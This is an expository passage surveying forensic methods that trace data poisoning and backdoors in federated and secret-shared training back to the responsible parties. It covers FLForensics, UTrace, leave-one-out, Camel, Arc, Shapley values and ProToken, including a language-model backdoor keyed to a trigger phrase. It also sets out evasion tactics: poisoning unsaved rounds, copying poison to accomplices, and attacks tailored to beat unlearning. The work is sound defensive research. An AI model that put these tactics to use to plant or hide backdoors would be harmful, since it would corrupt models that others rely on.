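Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics in the same default setting as FLDetector, with a fifth of the clients malicious. For each dataset they picked one misclassified target input at random. The table shows the share of honest clients wrongly accused, first by a version that uses only $s_i$ and then by the full method. The figures come from the paper's 2024 version.

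| Dataset | Scaling | ALIE | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.5% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 11.3% → 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 10.0% → 0% |
| MNIST | 12.5% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 10.0% → 0% |
| Sentiment140 | 12.5% → 2.5% | 12.5% → 0% | 10.0% → 3.8% |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 12.5% → 0% | 15.6% → 0% | 12.5% → 3.1% |

The control score is clearly worth including. On CIFAR-10, the simpler version's FPR of 12.5% means it accused 10 of the 80 honest clients. The simulation divides the clients into ten groups, each rich in one label, so this is about as many as we would expect if the simpler version accused the whole group rich in the target label.

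The full method also named every malicious client except under the edge attack, where it missed two of 20 on CIFAR-10 and one of eight on ImageNet-Fruits. Even with the two missed attackers still taking part, retraining without the accused clients cut the CIFAR-10 attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%. The scores come from only one misclassified input per dataset, though, and another input might have produced different scores.

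Most changes to the default CIFAR-10 setting had little effect on FLForensics's results. With 40% of clients malicious, it missed 5% of them and accused no honest clients. Across four degrees of non-IID data, it missed at most 15% of malicious clients. When the server used FLAME, an aggregation rule that tries to filter out poisoned updates, the false positive rate was 3.8% under the scaling attack and 10% under the edge attack. Under a clean-label attack, which subtly altered pictures of cats so that the model would process them like dogs, FLForensics identified every malicious client but also accused five honest ones.

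The method also works on individual examples in centralised training, if each example's gradient replaces a client's update. On an unbalanced sample of 20,431 CIFAR-10 images, where the target label was one of the common ones, the full method wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean images, compared with 19.4% without the control score.

The record for the default CIFAR-10 test is about 15 gigabytes, which is more than FLForensics needs. It made no errors with 50 checkpoints instead of 150, and with only ten it wrongly flagged three honest clients. But the record grows in proportion to the model's size. Each CIFAR-10 update is about one megabyte. For a model with a billion parameters, at four bytes each, 150 checkpoints from 100 clients would occupy about 60 terabytes. The stored updates are also a privacy risk, because an intruder who reaches the server after training would find material that the server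 could otherwise have deleted.

### Weak, intermittent and untargeted attacks

The theorems' first assumption is that malicious clients attack in every saved round, so an obvious way to evade FLForensics is to attack in fewer rounds. Jia and colleagues used the scaling attack on CIFAR-10 to test this and several ways of changing the trigger.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Malicious clients missed | Honest clients accused |
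|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 68.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Every fifth round | 73.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every tenth round | 11.6% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Each round with probability 0.5 | 54.5% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Each round with probability 0.2 | 20.0% | 35% | 1.3% |
| Trigger at random positions | 10.2% | 30% | 0% |
| White square, 3 × 3 pixels | 14.2% | 0% | 0% |
| White square, 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 100% | 12.5% |

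The FLForensics paper concludes that the attacker faces a dilemma, because attacks that escape FLForensics do not work well. The table broadly supports this. It also shows that with the smallest trigger, the attack failed completely, and FLForensics missed all 20 malicious clients and accused ten honest ones. Its rule always accuses someone, so it is liable to make such false accusations.

The dilemma is less reassuring when the attacker needs only one success and can try repeatedly. A 20% success rate is poor for someone with a single chance, but a fraudster who could make ten independent attempts would get at least one through 89% of the time. In that test, FLForensics missed seven of the 20 malicious clients.

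The tests also leave open whether a client could escape detection by poisoning only the rounds the server doesn't save. The server saves every tenth round, and the tested attacks came every second, fifth or tenth round, so either all the saved rounds contained an attack or none did. The perfect detection at intervals of two and five suggests that all of them did. A client that knew the schedule could poison the other nine rounds in every ten, and the record would hold only honest updates from it. Its attack should lose little strength. Saving rounds at random and keeping the choice secret would make this much harder.

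Jia and colleagues found FLForensics ineffective against untargeted poisoning, which defeats it for a different reason. The method depends on a contrast between the target input and a control input, and an attack that degrades the model everywhere produces no such contrast.

### Scoring examples that nobody can see

Secure multi-party training has no client updates to score, so UTrace scores the secret-shared training examples and combines each data owner's scores into one.

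The score for an example comes from an earlier method for centralised training named Gradient Aggregated Similarity (GAS). Let $z$ be a training example with its label, and $\hat{z}$ the misclassified input with the wrong label the model gave it. The score is

$$I(z, \hat{z}) = \sum_{t \in \Omega} \alpha_t\, \frac{\nabla\ell(z; w_t)^\top\, \nabla\ell(\hat{z}; w_t)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(z; w_t)\rVert \;\lVert\nabla\ell(\hat{z}; w_t)\rVert}$$

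The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The idea is similar to FLForensics. Training on $z$ moves the parameters against its gradient, and if the gradient of $\hat{z}$ points the same way, the step also makes the model more confident in the wrong answer. An example that the model has already learned has a short gradient, so it would get little weight if the product were not divided by the gradients' lengths.

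Scoring an owner by the average over all its examples can hide a small amount of poison. Suppose an owner has 5,000 examples, of which 50 are poisoned and have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while the rest average zero. The overall average is 0.009, so an honest owner whose examples average 0.02 would look more suspicious. UTrace instead averages only the $k$ highest scores in each owner's dataset. With $k = 32$, the malicious owner scores 0.9, and the honest one scores the average of its 32 most similar examples, perhaps 0.4.

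Choosing $k$ is difficult because the investigator does not know which attack to expect. On CIFAR-10, Rose and colleagues found that values below 16 weakened the method and that 32 worked well against several attacks. With four malicious owners and the BadNets backdoor, the TPR fell from nearly 100% at $k = 32$ to under 40% at $k = 64$. Against a subpopulation attack, which mislabels a group of similar images, the best value was 256. They attribute the harm from a large $k$ to honest examples entering the average. But the BadNets attack used 2,500 poisoned images, or about 625 for each of the four owners, so the top 64 could all have been poisoned. Either many of the poisoned images scored low or the drop had another cause.

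UTrace sets its threshold using models trained without poisoned data, so unlike FLForensics, it can analyze an error without flagging any owner. But it has no control score to protect an honest owner who has many examples with the target label. Its experiments barely test this weakness because they give all owners nearly the same mix of labels.

### Storing gradients cheaply

UTrace would need about 110 terabytes to store its gradients in full for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, the image model in these tests. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 50 checkpoints produce 2.5 million gradients. Each gradient contains about 11 million numbers, one for each model parameter, and each number takes four bytes.

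Rose and colleagues reduce this in two steps. First, they keep only the gradient for the last layer or two, where much of the variation in gradient size occurs. Computing this part takes little more computation than running the model once on the example. For ResNet-18, the last layer has 5,130 parameters, which reduces the total to about 51 gigabytes. They report only a marginal loss of accuracy in general.

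The second step is a random projection. The servers multiply each gradient by a matrix $G$ with $r$ rows, whose entries are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/r$. This shortens a gradient to $r$ numbers but preserves products on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Gu)^\top (Gv)\right] = u^\top v$$

With $r = 64$, the CIFAR-10 gradients take up about 0.64 gigabytes before secret sharing, less than the 50 saved copies of the model. In any one comparison of two unrelated gradients of length 1, the projected product typically misses the true value of 0 by about 0.125. Reusing a single matrix could repeat the same error at every checkpoint, but UTrace draws a new one each time, so the errors tend to cancel. Over 50 equally weighted checkpoints, the typical error of the average falls to about 0.018.

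FLForensics could in principle use the same trick, because it too needs only products between stored vectors and the gradient of the misclassified input.

The secret-shared computation is still slow. Division and square roots take a long time in MPC, so UTrace first ranks an owner's examples by plain dot product, keeps the top 512 on CIFAR-10, and computes cosine similarities only for those. This shortcut failed to select the relevant poisoned examples in text, where UTrace has to compute the cosine similarity for every example. On CIFAR-10, the one-time preparation of gradients took 374 hours on a local network if the servers followed the protocol, and 1,372 hours with protection against servers that might cheat. Each traceback then took 44 to 217 seconds on the local network, but about six hours over a simulated long-distance network with the stronger protection.

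### How well UTrace finds data owners

The 2024 version of *UTrace* reports tests with ten attacks on four datasets, mostly with ten data owners. The total amount of poison is the same whether one owner holds it or several share it. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) at the threshold meant to produce a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%.

| Attack | One malicious owner | Four malicious owners |
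|---|---|---|
| BadNets (CIFAR-10) | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation (CIFAR-10) | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew, clean-label (CIFAR-10) | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent, clean-label backdoor (CIFAR-10) | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Writing style as trigger (film reviews) | 100% | 85.2% |
| Randomly chosen features as trigger (malware) | 32.8% | 1.6% |
| Influential features as trigger (malware) | 100% | 98.4% |

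The FPR never rose above 0.1% in these seven attacks, so an accusation from UTrace would be strong evidence, but a failure to accuse is much weaker evidence. Accuracy varies greatly between attacks, even on the same malware data. The two malware attacks use different triggers, and only the first mislabels its poison. Rose and colleagues suggest that the accuracy gap may arise because a trigger built from features the model already relies on leaves a more prominent mark in the gradients.

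As with Witches' Brew, the ranking can remain accurate where the threshold fails. Its mean average precision was 0.99 for the subpopulation attack with four malicious owners, so an investigator who could examine the top-ranked owners by other means would find the ranking much more useful than the threshold's accusations.

UTrace relies on poisoned examples having gradients aligned with that of the misclassified input. This held in all the attacks Rose and colleagues tested, but they suggest that poison might instead alter the model's earlier, feature-extracting layers and affect the target input indirectly. Keeping only last-layer gradients would make such poison harder to detect. Evenly spaced checkpoints may also miss an attack that the model learns very early or very late.

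At a given checkpoint, a poisoned example's cosine similarity with the misclassified input is the same no matter how many owners hold copies of it, so each accomplice's copy looks as suspicious as it would if it were the only one. A test that deletes one owner's data and checks whether the output changes can miss an accomplice, because the remaining copies can keep the backdoor working.

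## Removing one party at a time and checking whether the fault goes away

FLForensics and UTrace infer responsibility from the directions of gradients, which would be hard to explain to an accused hospital. A more direct test, called leave-one-out, is to train the model again without that hospital's data. If the new model classifies the input correctly, but leaving out any other single hospital doesn't fix the error, the fault depended on the accused hospital's data. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, names simplicity as the greatest strength of leave-one-out tests and notes that even laypeople can understand them. The test also makes no assumptions about what poison looks like and works with any kind of model.

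The test finds a cause but does not show intent. An honest labelling mistake would produce the same result as an attack, and removing an honest party with rare data might too.

### One retraining per party

Let $w$ be the parameters of the original model and $w_{-i}$ those of a model trained without party $i$. The score for party $i$ is

$$s_i = \ell(x, y; w_{-i}) - \ell(x, y; w)$$

where $x$ is the misclassified input and $y$ the wrong label. A positive score means that the model is less confident in the mistake without party $i$. Suppose the original model gives the wrong label a probability of 95%, and removing hospital A cuts this to 2%. The loss rises from 0.05 to 3.91, so A scores 3.86. If removing hospital B only cuts the probability to 94%, B scores 0.01.

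*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) computes the same difference in loss for single training examples and checks a faster estimate against this true value.

This method requires one retraining per party, so 100 clients require 100 retrainings. That is practical for a small image classifier trained in the ordinary way, but much less so in MPC. *Holding Secrets Accountable* estimates that training a fairly small CIFAR-10 classifier in MPC takes 15 hours on a local network with servers that follow the protocol, and 49 weeks over a long-distance network with protection against servers that cheat. Testing ten parties one after another would therefore take about six days in the first setting and about nine years in the second.

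### Chance differences between training runs

Training starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in random order, so two models trained on the same data can give different outputs for the same input. Suppose a mistake appears in 70% of training runs that include everyone's data. If an investigator retrains once without an innocent party, the mistake has a 30% chance of vanishing anyway. If the investigator tests nine innocent parties this way, about three will look guilty on average, and there is a 96% chance that at least one will.

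The investigator therefore needs several training runs without each party, and several with everyone for comparison. Reusing the original random seed wouldn't solve the problem, because removing a party changes the batches of examples and everything computed from them. According to the survey, the number of runs grows with $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the acceptable error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. For example, if the loss on the input varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, getting the error in each score down to 0.2 takes 50 runs without each party and 50 with everyone, or 550 runs for ten parties.

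*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows that noise can hide the effect of removing a single example. In its experiments, small neural networks were trained on a dataset about concrete, with one example left out at a time. The outputs varied so much from run to run, and so little with the choice of removed example, that the predicted effects of removal had almost no correlation with the measured effects. The two correlated only when both were averaged over many random seeds.

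Removing a party's whole dataset usually affects the model far more than removing one example. If a single hospital holds all the poisoned data and removing that hospital changes the loss by 3.86, retraining once without it may be enough to reveal the effect. Noise is a bigger problem when an attack works only some of the time or the poisoned data is spread across several parties.

*f-INE* (2025) includes the randomness of training in its definition of influence. It measures how easily one could distinguish the range of results that training produces with certain data from the range it produces without them. This definition is well suited to accusations because an investigator could state how often an innocent party would produce an equally large difference.

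### Camel replaces retraining with unlearning

Camel, the method Lycklama and colleagues developed for auditing models trained in MPC, avoids full retraining. It uses approximate unlearning, much as Shan and colleagues do for clusters of examples, but unlearns one party's entire dataset at a time. The version in *Holding Secrets Accountable* works as follows:

1. For party $i$, replace the label on each of its examples with equal probabilities for every class, such as 10% for each of ten classes.
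2. Continue training the finished model for a few epochs, or passes through the data, so that it becomes unsure about those examples.
3. Measure the adjusted model's loss on the misclassified input with the wrong label. A high loss means that the model has lost confidence in its mistake.
4. Repeat this for every party and flag those whose losses are unusually high.

Camel uses the median absolute deviation to decide what is unusual. This is the median of the values' distances from their own median, and one extreme value barely affects it. Suppose five parties have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 3.1. The median is 0.3, the distances from it are 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 2.8, and the median distance is 0.1. The last party's loss is 28 times that distance above the median, while every other loss is within 0.1 of the median.

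With $N$ parties and $E$ epochs of unlearning for each, Camel needs $N \times E$ epochs. In the CIFAR-10 settings that Rose and colleagues used to test unlearning, that is 10 × 5 = 50 epochs. Ten full retrainings would take the equivalent of about 270, since the original training took 30 epochs and each retraining would use 90% of the data. The unlearning doesn't depend on the misclassified input, so the servers can do it once and keep the ten adjusted models. For each later investigation, they only have to run the input through those models.

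Adjusting the model instead of retraining it weakens the evidence, because Camel's adjusted model has learned to be unsure about a hospital's examples, which is different from never having been trained on them. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) still describes it as an open challenge to check whether unlearning removes the influence of training data. An accused hospital could reasonably ask for proof that the adjusted model resembles one trained without its data.

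### Arc ties the audit to the original data

A leave-one-out test is fair only if everyone else contributes what they contributed before. In federated learning, a malicious client could poison the original training and then behave honestly in the retraining that leaves out hospital C. The fault would disappear, and the auditors would wrongly blame C. In MPC, a malicious data owner could give the auditors a cleaned-up dataset.

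Arc, the framework in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, guards against the second trick using commitments, short values that each fix a piece of data without revealing it.

- **Training.** Each owner commits to its dataset, and the servers check that the secret-shared data match. After training, the servers commit to the model and to the random numbers they used. The servers and the data owners then sign the whole set of commitments, which becomes the training receipt.
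- **Use.** When a user submits an input, the servers extend the receipt with commitments to that input and the model's answer. The user keeps the result, which takes up 720 bytes in the paper's tests, however large the model.
- **Audit.** The user presents the receipt, and the owners of the data and the model supply them again in secret-shared form. The servers verify the signatures and check everything against the commitments. If something doesn't match, the protocol stops and identifies whoever supplied it. Otherwise the audit function, such as Camel, runs.

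To check a large dataset with little computation, Arc treats the dataset's numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial. The dataset (3, 5) becomes $3B + 5B^2$, and a tampered version (3, 4) becomes $3B + 4B^2$. At $B = 2$, the first equals 26 and the second 22. Two different polynomials agree at only a few points, so comparing their values at one random point from an enormous range will almost certainly reveal a change. The servers can compute the value from their shares, and adding a random number to it keeps the data secret. In the 15-hour CIFAR-10 training run, Arc's checks added about four minutes.

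The receipt also prevents a user from requesting an audit of an answer the model never gave, but a user can still craft a strange input, get a genuine answer to it and then request an audit. Arc requires the owners to keep their data, so an owner that has lawfully deleted its records cannot take part in the audit.

### Two hospitals with the same poison

Suppose hospitals A and B hold the same poisoned scans, while C and D are honest. If the investigator removes only A or only B, the other's copy keeps the backdoor working. Removing C or D doesn't help either. All four hospitals therefore score about zero, and the test can't distinguish A and B from the honest hospitals.

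Rose and colleagues prove an idealised version of this in Theorem A.2. Suppose every owner holds either a clean dataset or a poisoned one, the same two datasets throughout, and $\alpha$ is the share of owners with the clean one. Let $\Theta_c$ be the set of models with the lowest loss on the clean data, and $\Theta_p$ the set with the lowest loss on the poisoned data. They prove that if at least one model belongs to both sets, then for every $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, the models with the lowest loss on the combined data are exactly those in $\Theta_c \cap \Theta_p$.

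The proof is short. A model's loss on the combined data is

$$\alpha L_c + (1 - \alpha) L_p$$

where $L_c$ and $L_p$ are its losses on the two datasets. A model that belongs to both sets makes each term as small as possible, so nothing can beat it, and a model that falls short on either dataset does worse. This is true whatever the value of $\alpha$. In the hospital example, $\alpha$ is 1/2 at first, 2/3 without A and 1/3 without C. The best models are the same in all three cases, and they all contain the backdoor. Removing both A and B raises $\alpha$ to 1, where the theorem no longer applies.

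The compatibility condition, that one model can do as well as possible on both datasets, is plausible for backdoors. If no clean input carries the trigger, a large enough model can give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present and the right answer when it isn't.

The condition fails when the datasets contradict each other. Suppose C and D label a scan "tumour", while A and B label the same scan "healthy". No model can fit both labels perfectly, and the best compromise gives "healthy" a probability of 1/2. This falls to 1/3 without A and rises to 2/3 without C. A then scores +0.41 and C scores −0.29, so the leave-one-out test works even though A has an accomplice.

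The theorem also applies to the best possible models, which real training may not reach. Halving the poison could weaken a backdoor enough for the test to detect, and accomplices may not hold identical data. Still, the precaution is easy for the attacker, who only has to copy the poison into a second dataset it controls.

### Why rough unlearning can do better than retraining

The theorem implies that making unlearning more accurate would not help, because exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining and so fails in the same way. Approximate unlearning has an accidental advantage, because it trains the model to give uncertain predictions on poisoned examples.

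Rose and colleagues analyse this for a backdoor whose trigger never appears in clean data. Let $p$ be the probability that the poisoned model gives the wrong label to an input with the trigger, $C$ the number of classes and $q$ the share of all the poison that one owner holds. In their idealised model, unlearning that owner changes the probability to

$$(1 - q)\,p + \frac{q}{C}$$

With ten classes and $p$ at 99.9%, unlearning a sole culprit lowers $p$ to 10%. Unlearning one of four equal accomplices lowers it to 77%, which raises the loss from 0.001 to 0.26. Unlearning an honest owner changes nothing, because $q = 0$. The accomplices should therefore still rank above the honest owners, but by a much smaller margin than a sole culprit would.

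### Removing groups of parties

An investigator could also remove A and B together. Without knowing whom to suspect, this means trying every possible group. For ten parties and up to four accomplices, the number of retrainings is

$$\binom{10}{1} + \binom{10}{2} + \binom{10}{3} + \binom{10}{4} = 10 + 45 + 120 + 210 = 385$$

The investigator can start with the smallest groups and stop when the fault disappears, so finding a pair of accomplices among ten parties would take at most 55 retrainings. The total grows quickly, though, and testing every group of up to eight parties out of twenty would take 263,949.

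More tests also produce more false leads. If removing an innocent group made the fault vanish by chance 1% of the time, 385 tests would give about four false leads. Leaving out four of ten parties also removes around 40% of the data, which could change the answer even if none of that data was poisoned.

Choosing the groups by similarity between examples would be more efficient. Clustering examples by gradient, as Shan and colleagues do, should put copies of the same poison together no matter who supplied them. Rose and colleagues consider this resource-intensive in MPC, because each round of clustering would have to process the whole training set to avoid leaking information about it.

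### Sharing the blame with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a joint result among those who produced it. Suppose the four hospitals' data is added one hospital at a time in a random order, and a model is trained after each addition. The hospital whose data makes the fault appear gets the blame, and a hospital's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which it gets the blame. Whichever of A and B is added first triggers the fault, so each has a value of 1/2, while C and D have 0.

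In general, let $v(S)$ be the strength of the fault in a model trained on the data of a group $S$. Party $i$'s value among $n$ parties is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where the sum covers every group that excludes $i$. The leave-one-out test looks only at the largest such group, which contains everyone else, and so misses the cases where A's arrival matters.

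Shapley values handle duplicated poison correctly in this example, although each party's share of the blame shrinks as the number of accomplices grows, so four identical accomplices get 1/4 each. The main drawback is that the calculation can require training a model for every possible group, up to $2^n$ models for $n$ parties. That is 16 trainings for four parties, 1,024 for ten and over a million for 20. Sampling random orders helps when there are many parties, but 100 sampled orders of ten parties could take up to 1,000 trainings, almost as many as the full calculation. Models trained on only one or two parties' data also make more ordinary mistakes, some of which may look like the fault under investigation.

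Arc includes a much faster Shapley calculation, which uses an exact formula for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input according to the most similar training examples. But this method scores individual examples, and it explains the simpler classifier's behaviour instead of the original model's.

### Unlearning and UTrace on the same attacks

Rose and colleagues compared UTrace with approximate unlearning of the kind Camel uses. The table gives both methods' TPRs on CIFAR-10 with ten data owners, taken from the 2024 version of their paper. Both methods used thresholds meant to produce an FPR of 0.1%.

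| Attack | Unlearning, one malicious owner | UTrace, one malicious owner | Unlearning, four malicious owners | UTrace, four malicious owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation | 92.1% | 72.2% | 1.6% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 79.4% | 35.3% | 9.4% | 0.2% |

Unlearning's perfect score on BadNets is misleading because its false positive rate with one malicious owner was 2.5%, compared with 0.02% for UTrace. With nine honest owners, a 2.5% rate means about two false accusations in every nine investigations. Rose and colleagues attribute these errors to the backdoored model's extreme confidence in its wrong answers. The loss is so close to zero that unlearning different honest owners can produce values several orders of magnitude apart, some of which look like outliers.

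The subpopulation attack results fit the duplication argument. Unlearning does better than UTrace when there is one malicious owner, but it falls behind when there are two, catching 54.8% against UTrace's 63.5%, and when there are four it almost never catches any. The paper's summary names Sleeper Agent as the only exception to UTrace's superiority, but the single-owner subpopulation result is another.

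Unlearning had a higher TPR than UTrace against Sleeper Agent for every number of malicious owners from one to four. It also ranked the malicious owners better, with a mean average precision of at least 0.98, compared with about 0.89 for UTrace. UTrace's lead on Witches' Brew is less certain because the test may have been small. The published percentages would fit a test of only 24 attacks, in which case UTrace caught the only malicious owner in 12 attacks and unlearning did so in six.

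The same paper's results on film reviews suggest that unlearning's main weakness is often its threshold for flagging owners. When the trigger was a fixed sentence and four owners shared the poison, unlearning flagged none of them, while UTrace caught 81.3%. But unlearning still ranked all four above every honest owner in every test, as it did with the three other text triggers. This fits the formula for approximate unlearning, which predicts that accomplices will rank above honest owners by a smaller margin. With a smaller margin, a threshold set on clean models can fail to flag any of them.

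Unlearning can also work well when several owners are malicious. On Fashion-MNIST, with BadNets poison spread over four owners, it caught 99.7% of them at an FPR of 0.08%, while UTrace caught 75.2%. On CIFAR-10, with eight of 20 owners malicious, unlearning caught every BadNets culprit at an FPR of 0.3%, while UTrace caught 43.2%. In the subpopulation attack, however, unlearning caught none and UTrace caught 60.2%. Since the methods fail on different attacks, an investigator who can run both would probably learn more than from either alone.

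### Attacks designed to defeat unlearning

Rose and colleagues also built three attacks that exploit the gap between approximate unlearning and actual retraining. In CIFAR-10 tests with a single malicious owner, unlearning identified the culprit 22.1%, 78.9% and 0.6% of the time under the three attacks, while UTrace did so at least 99.5% of the time under each. In the worst case, unlearning's mean reciprocal rank was 0.32, only slightly above the 0.29 of a random order.

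An attacker who knows that investigators rely on unlearning can therefore evade it without accomplices. On Fashion-MNIST, the same three attacks damaged the rankings less. With one malicious owner, unlearning's mean reciprocal rank stayed at 0.99 or above, though its true positive rate fell as low as 7.3%.

This comparison favours UTrace because the attacks target weaknesses in the competing method. Rose and colleagues leave attacks designed against UTrace to future work.

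### What each method costs in MPC

Camel takes longer than UTrace to prepare for investigations. For CIFAR-10 on a local network, Rose and colleagues report that Camel's unlearning takes 696 hours if the servers follow the protocol, compared with 374 hours for UTrace's. With protection against servers that might cheat, Camel takes 2,734 hours, again about twice as long as UTrace.

Each traceback is faster with Camel than with UTrace. With the stronger protection, one takes 27 seconds on a local network and 73 minutes over a long-distance network, between an eighth and a fifth of the time UTrace needs. Camel runs the misclassified input through only ten adjusted models, while UTrace goes through 50 checkpoints. But Camel takes so much longer to prepare that its total time would match UTrace's only after roughly 26,000 tracebacks on the local network.

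Whether Camel or UTrace is faster to prepare depends on the number of owners. Camel makes a separate adjusted model for each owner, so its preparation time should grow in proportion to the number of owners if the total amount of data stays the same. UTrace computes one set of gradients for the whole dataset however many owners there are. At the reported speeds, Camel's preparation would take about 70 hours per owner with servers that follow the protocol, so it would be faster to prepare than UTrace for five owners or fewer.

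## Following an output back through neurons, data fingerprints and planted marks

Lineage methods try to trace a wrong output back to a party without changing the model, whereas retraining and unlearning change it to see whether a fault disappears. They may use neurons that the server made by averaging the clients' neurons, stored descriptions of the training examples, or a mark that someone hid in the data before training.

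### Dividing a neuron's output among clients

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through an activation function. Under Federated Averaging, each weight in the global model is an average of the clients' weights. Let $v_i$ be the neuron's weights in client $i$'s local model, $p_i$ the client's share of the training data, and $z$ the neuron's inputs. The total before activation is

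$$\Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^{\top} z = \sum_i p_i \,(v_i^\top z)$$

so client $i$'s share of it is exactly $p_i\, v_i^\top z$. Suppose clients A and B have equal amounts of data and the inputs are (1, 2). A's weights are (2, 1) and B's are (−1, 0), so the global weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the total is 1.5. A's share is 2 and B's is −0.5, which add up to 1.5.

The split stops being exact at the activation function. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative totals with zero. The global neuron still outputs 1.5, but applying ReLU to the two shares gives 2 and 0, which add up to 2. The next layer then receives inputs that all the clients' weights produced together. Each neuron's total can therefore be split exactly given its inputs, but the model's final answer can't. If the server combines updates by taking medians, even the split within a neuron fails, because a median isn't a weighted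 sum with fixed weights.

### TraceFL for classifiers

Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, used this identity to build a traceback method for classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Run the input through the global model and record what goes into each neuron.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's answer with respect to each neuron's output, which shows how much the answer depends on that neuron.
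3. Feed the recorded inputs to each client's version of the neuron to get the client's share, and multiply it by the gradient.
4. Add up each client's results, giving later layers more weight, and name the client with the highest total.

The total is an approximation, much like a gradient-based influence score for a single round, because it uses the gradient in place of the full computation after the neuron.

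TraceFL converts the totals into percentages that add up to 100, and Gill and colleagues suggest reading these percentages as confidence. But they depend on the scale of the totals. Totals of 12 and 10 become 88% and 12%, while totals of 1.2 and 1.0 become 55% and 45%. Some client always ranks first, even if no client did anything wrong.

TraceFL's reported accuracy is about 99% across 30 settings, which combine two tests. In 12 settings the model's answer was correct, and TraceFL passed if the client it named had training examples with that label. Several clients may have such examples, so passing is weak evidence that TraceFL can find a culprit. In the other 18 settings, which are more relevant, one client in ten had mislabelled data, such as images of cancer-associated tissue labelled as fat. TraceFL named that client 99.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. FedDebug,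 an earlier tool that looks for the client whose neurons behave differently from the others', was right 32% of the time on the image datasets.

TraceFL also worked when noise was added to the clients' weights for privacy, and took 3.7 seconds per trace on average. Gill and colleagues tested it with up to 1,000 clients, but it scores only those that took part in the round under investigation, so in the 1,000-client test it was choosing among ten. If the client that planted a backdoor does not take part in the last round, tracing the final model this way can only name the wrong client.

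### ProToken for language models

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and every token depends on those before it. Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *ProToken*, adapted neuron tracing to this setting. For each token, ProToken takes a layer of the global model, swaps in client $i$'s weights and keeps the global model's input to that layer. It then compares the layer's new output $h$ with the gradient $g$ of the chosen token's score:

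$$P_i = \sum_{j} \sum_{\ell} \big\langle h_{i,j}^{\ell},\; g_{j}^{\ell} \big\rangle$$

Here $j$ runs over the tokens of the response and $\ell$ over the selected layers. The angle brackets denote the inner product. The client with the highest total is the suspect.

The gradient filters out activity unrelated to the token. Suppose a layer has two outputs and the gradient is (2, 0), so only the first output matters. Client A's weights produce (0.9, 0.1) and client B's produce (0.5, 5.0). B's output is much larger, but the inner products with the gradient are 1.8 for A and 1.0 for B, so A ranks first.

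Tracing every parameter would be too slow, requiring 500 billion calculations for a model with a billion parameters, five clients and a 100-token response. ProToken uses only two layers in each of the last few blocks of the network, on the theory that these hold most of the task-specific knowledge. When it monitored anywhere from three layers to nearly all of them, it took between one and two seconds and made no errors on five test inputs per model.

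Adding up the scores over the whole response helps because a single token may reveal little. In one example, a question about migraine treatment contains a trigger phrase and the model refuses to answer. The clients score about the same on "I'm", which the model could already write before any federated training. The malicious client's score begins to stand out at "sorry", and its lead grows over the rest of the refusal.

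### ProToken compared with guessing

The main test had six clients, two of which had trained on a trigger phrase paired with a fixed refusal. It covered all 16 combinations of four models and four subjects: medicine, finance, mathematics and coding. The models had between 270 million and one billion parameters. ProToken was scored as correct if it named either of the two malicious clients, so a random guess would succeed a third of the time.

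| Test | Culprits | Guessing | ProToken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected layers together | 2 of 6 | 33% | 98.62% |
| One layer at a time | 2 of 6 | 33% | 66.34% |
| One layer at a time, without gradients | 2 of 6 | 33% | 35.71% |
| Larger test, Gemma model | 25 of 55 | 45% | 92.00% |
| Larger test, Qwen model | 25 of 55 | 45% | 95.24% |

The 98.62% accuracy is an average of results ranging from 40% to 100%. Accuracy was lower in the first round or two, when the models had barely learned the backdoor. The average is still far above chance, and in all 16 combinations both culprits' scores did not overlap with those of the four honest clients. That separation is better evidence than the accuracy figure because an investigator could have used it to identify both culprits.

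The method's performance depends almost entirely on gradients. Without them, single layers did hardly better than guessing. A method that ignored the data would come within three percentage points of their accuracy, though Gill and colleagues call that accuracy "non-trivial".

The paper calls the drop in accuracy with 55 clients modest, but a random guess was more likely to be right in that test. With six clients, ProToken made about 2% as many errors as random guessing would. With 55, it made 15% as many on Gemma and 9% on Qwen. The larger test also doesn't show whether ProToken could find a single culprit among 55 clients, which is much harder than naming any one of 25 culprits.

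A fixed refusal is also unusually easy to trace, because no honest client trained on it. If a poisoned medical model gave a wrong dose in an otherwise normal answer, the output would be harder to trace, because honest clients would also have trained the model to produce most of the tokens.

### Looking up the nearest training examples

Neuron tracing needs the clients' separate models, which don't exist in CalTrain, the system described in Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues' *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (2018). Contributors send encrypted data to a central server, which decrypts it only inside protected hardware. Because there is one model and no client updates, CalTrain records who supplied each example.

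After training, CalTrain runs every example through the finished model inside the protected hardware and stores four things:

- a fingerprint, which is the output of the model's second-to-last layer, scaled to length 1
- the example's label
- the contributor who supplied it
- a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the example

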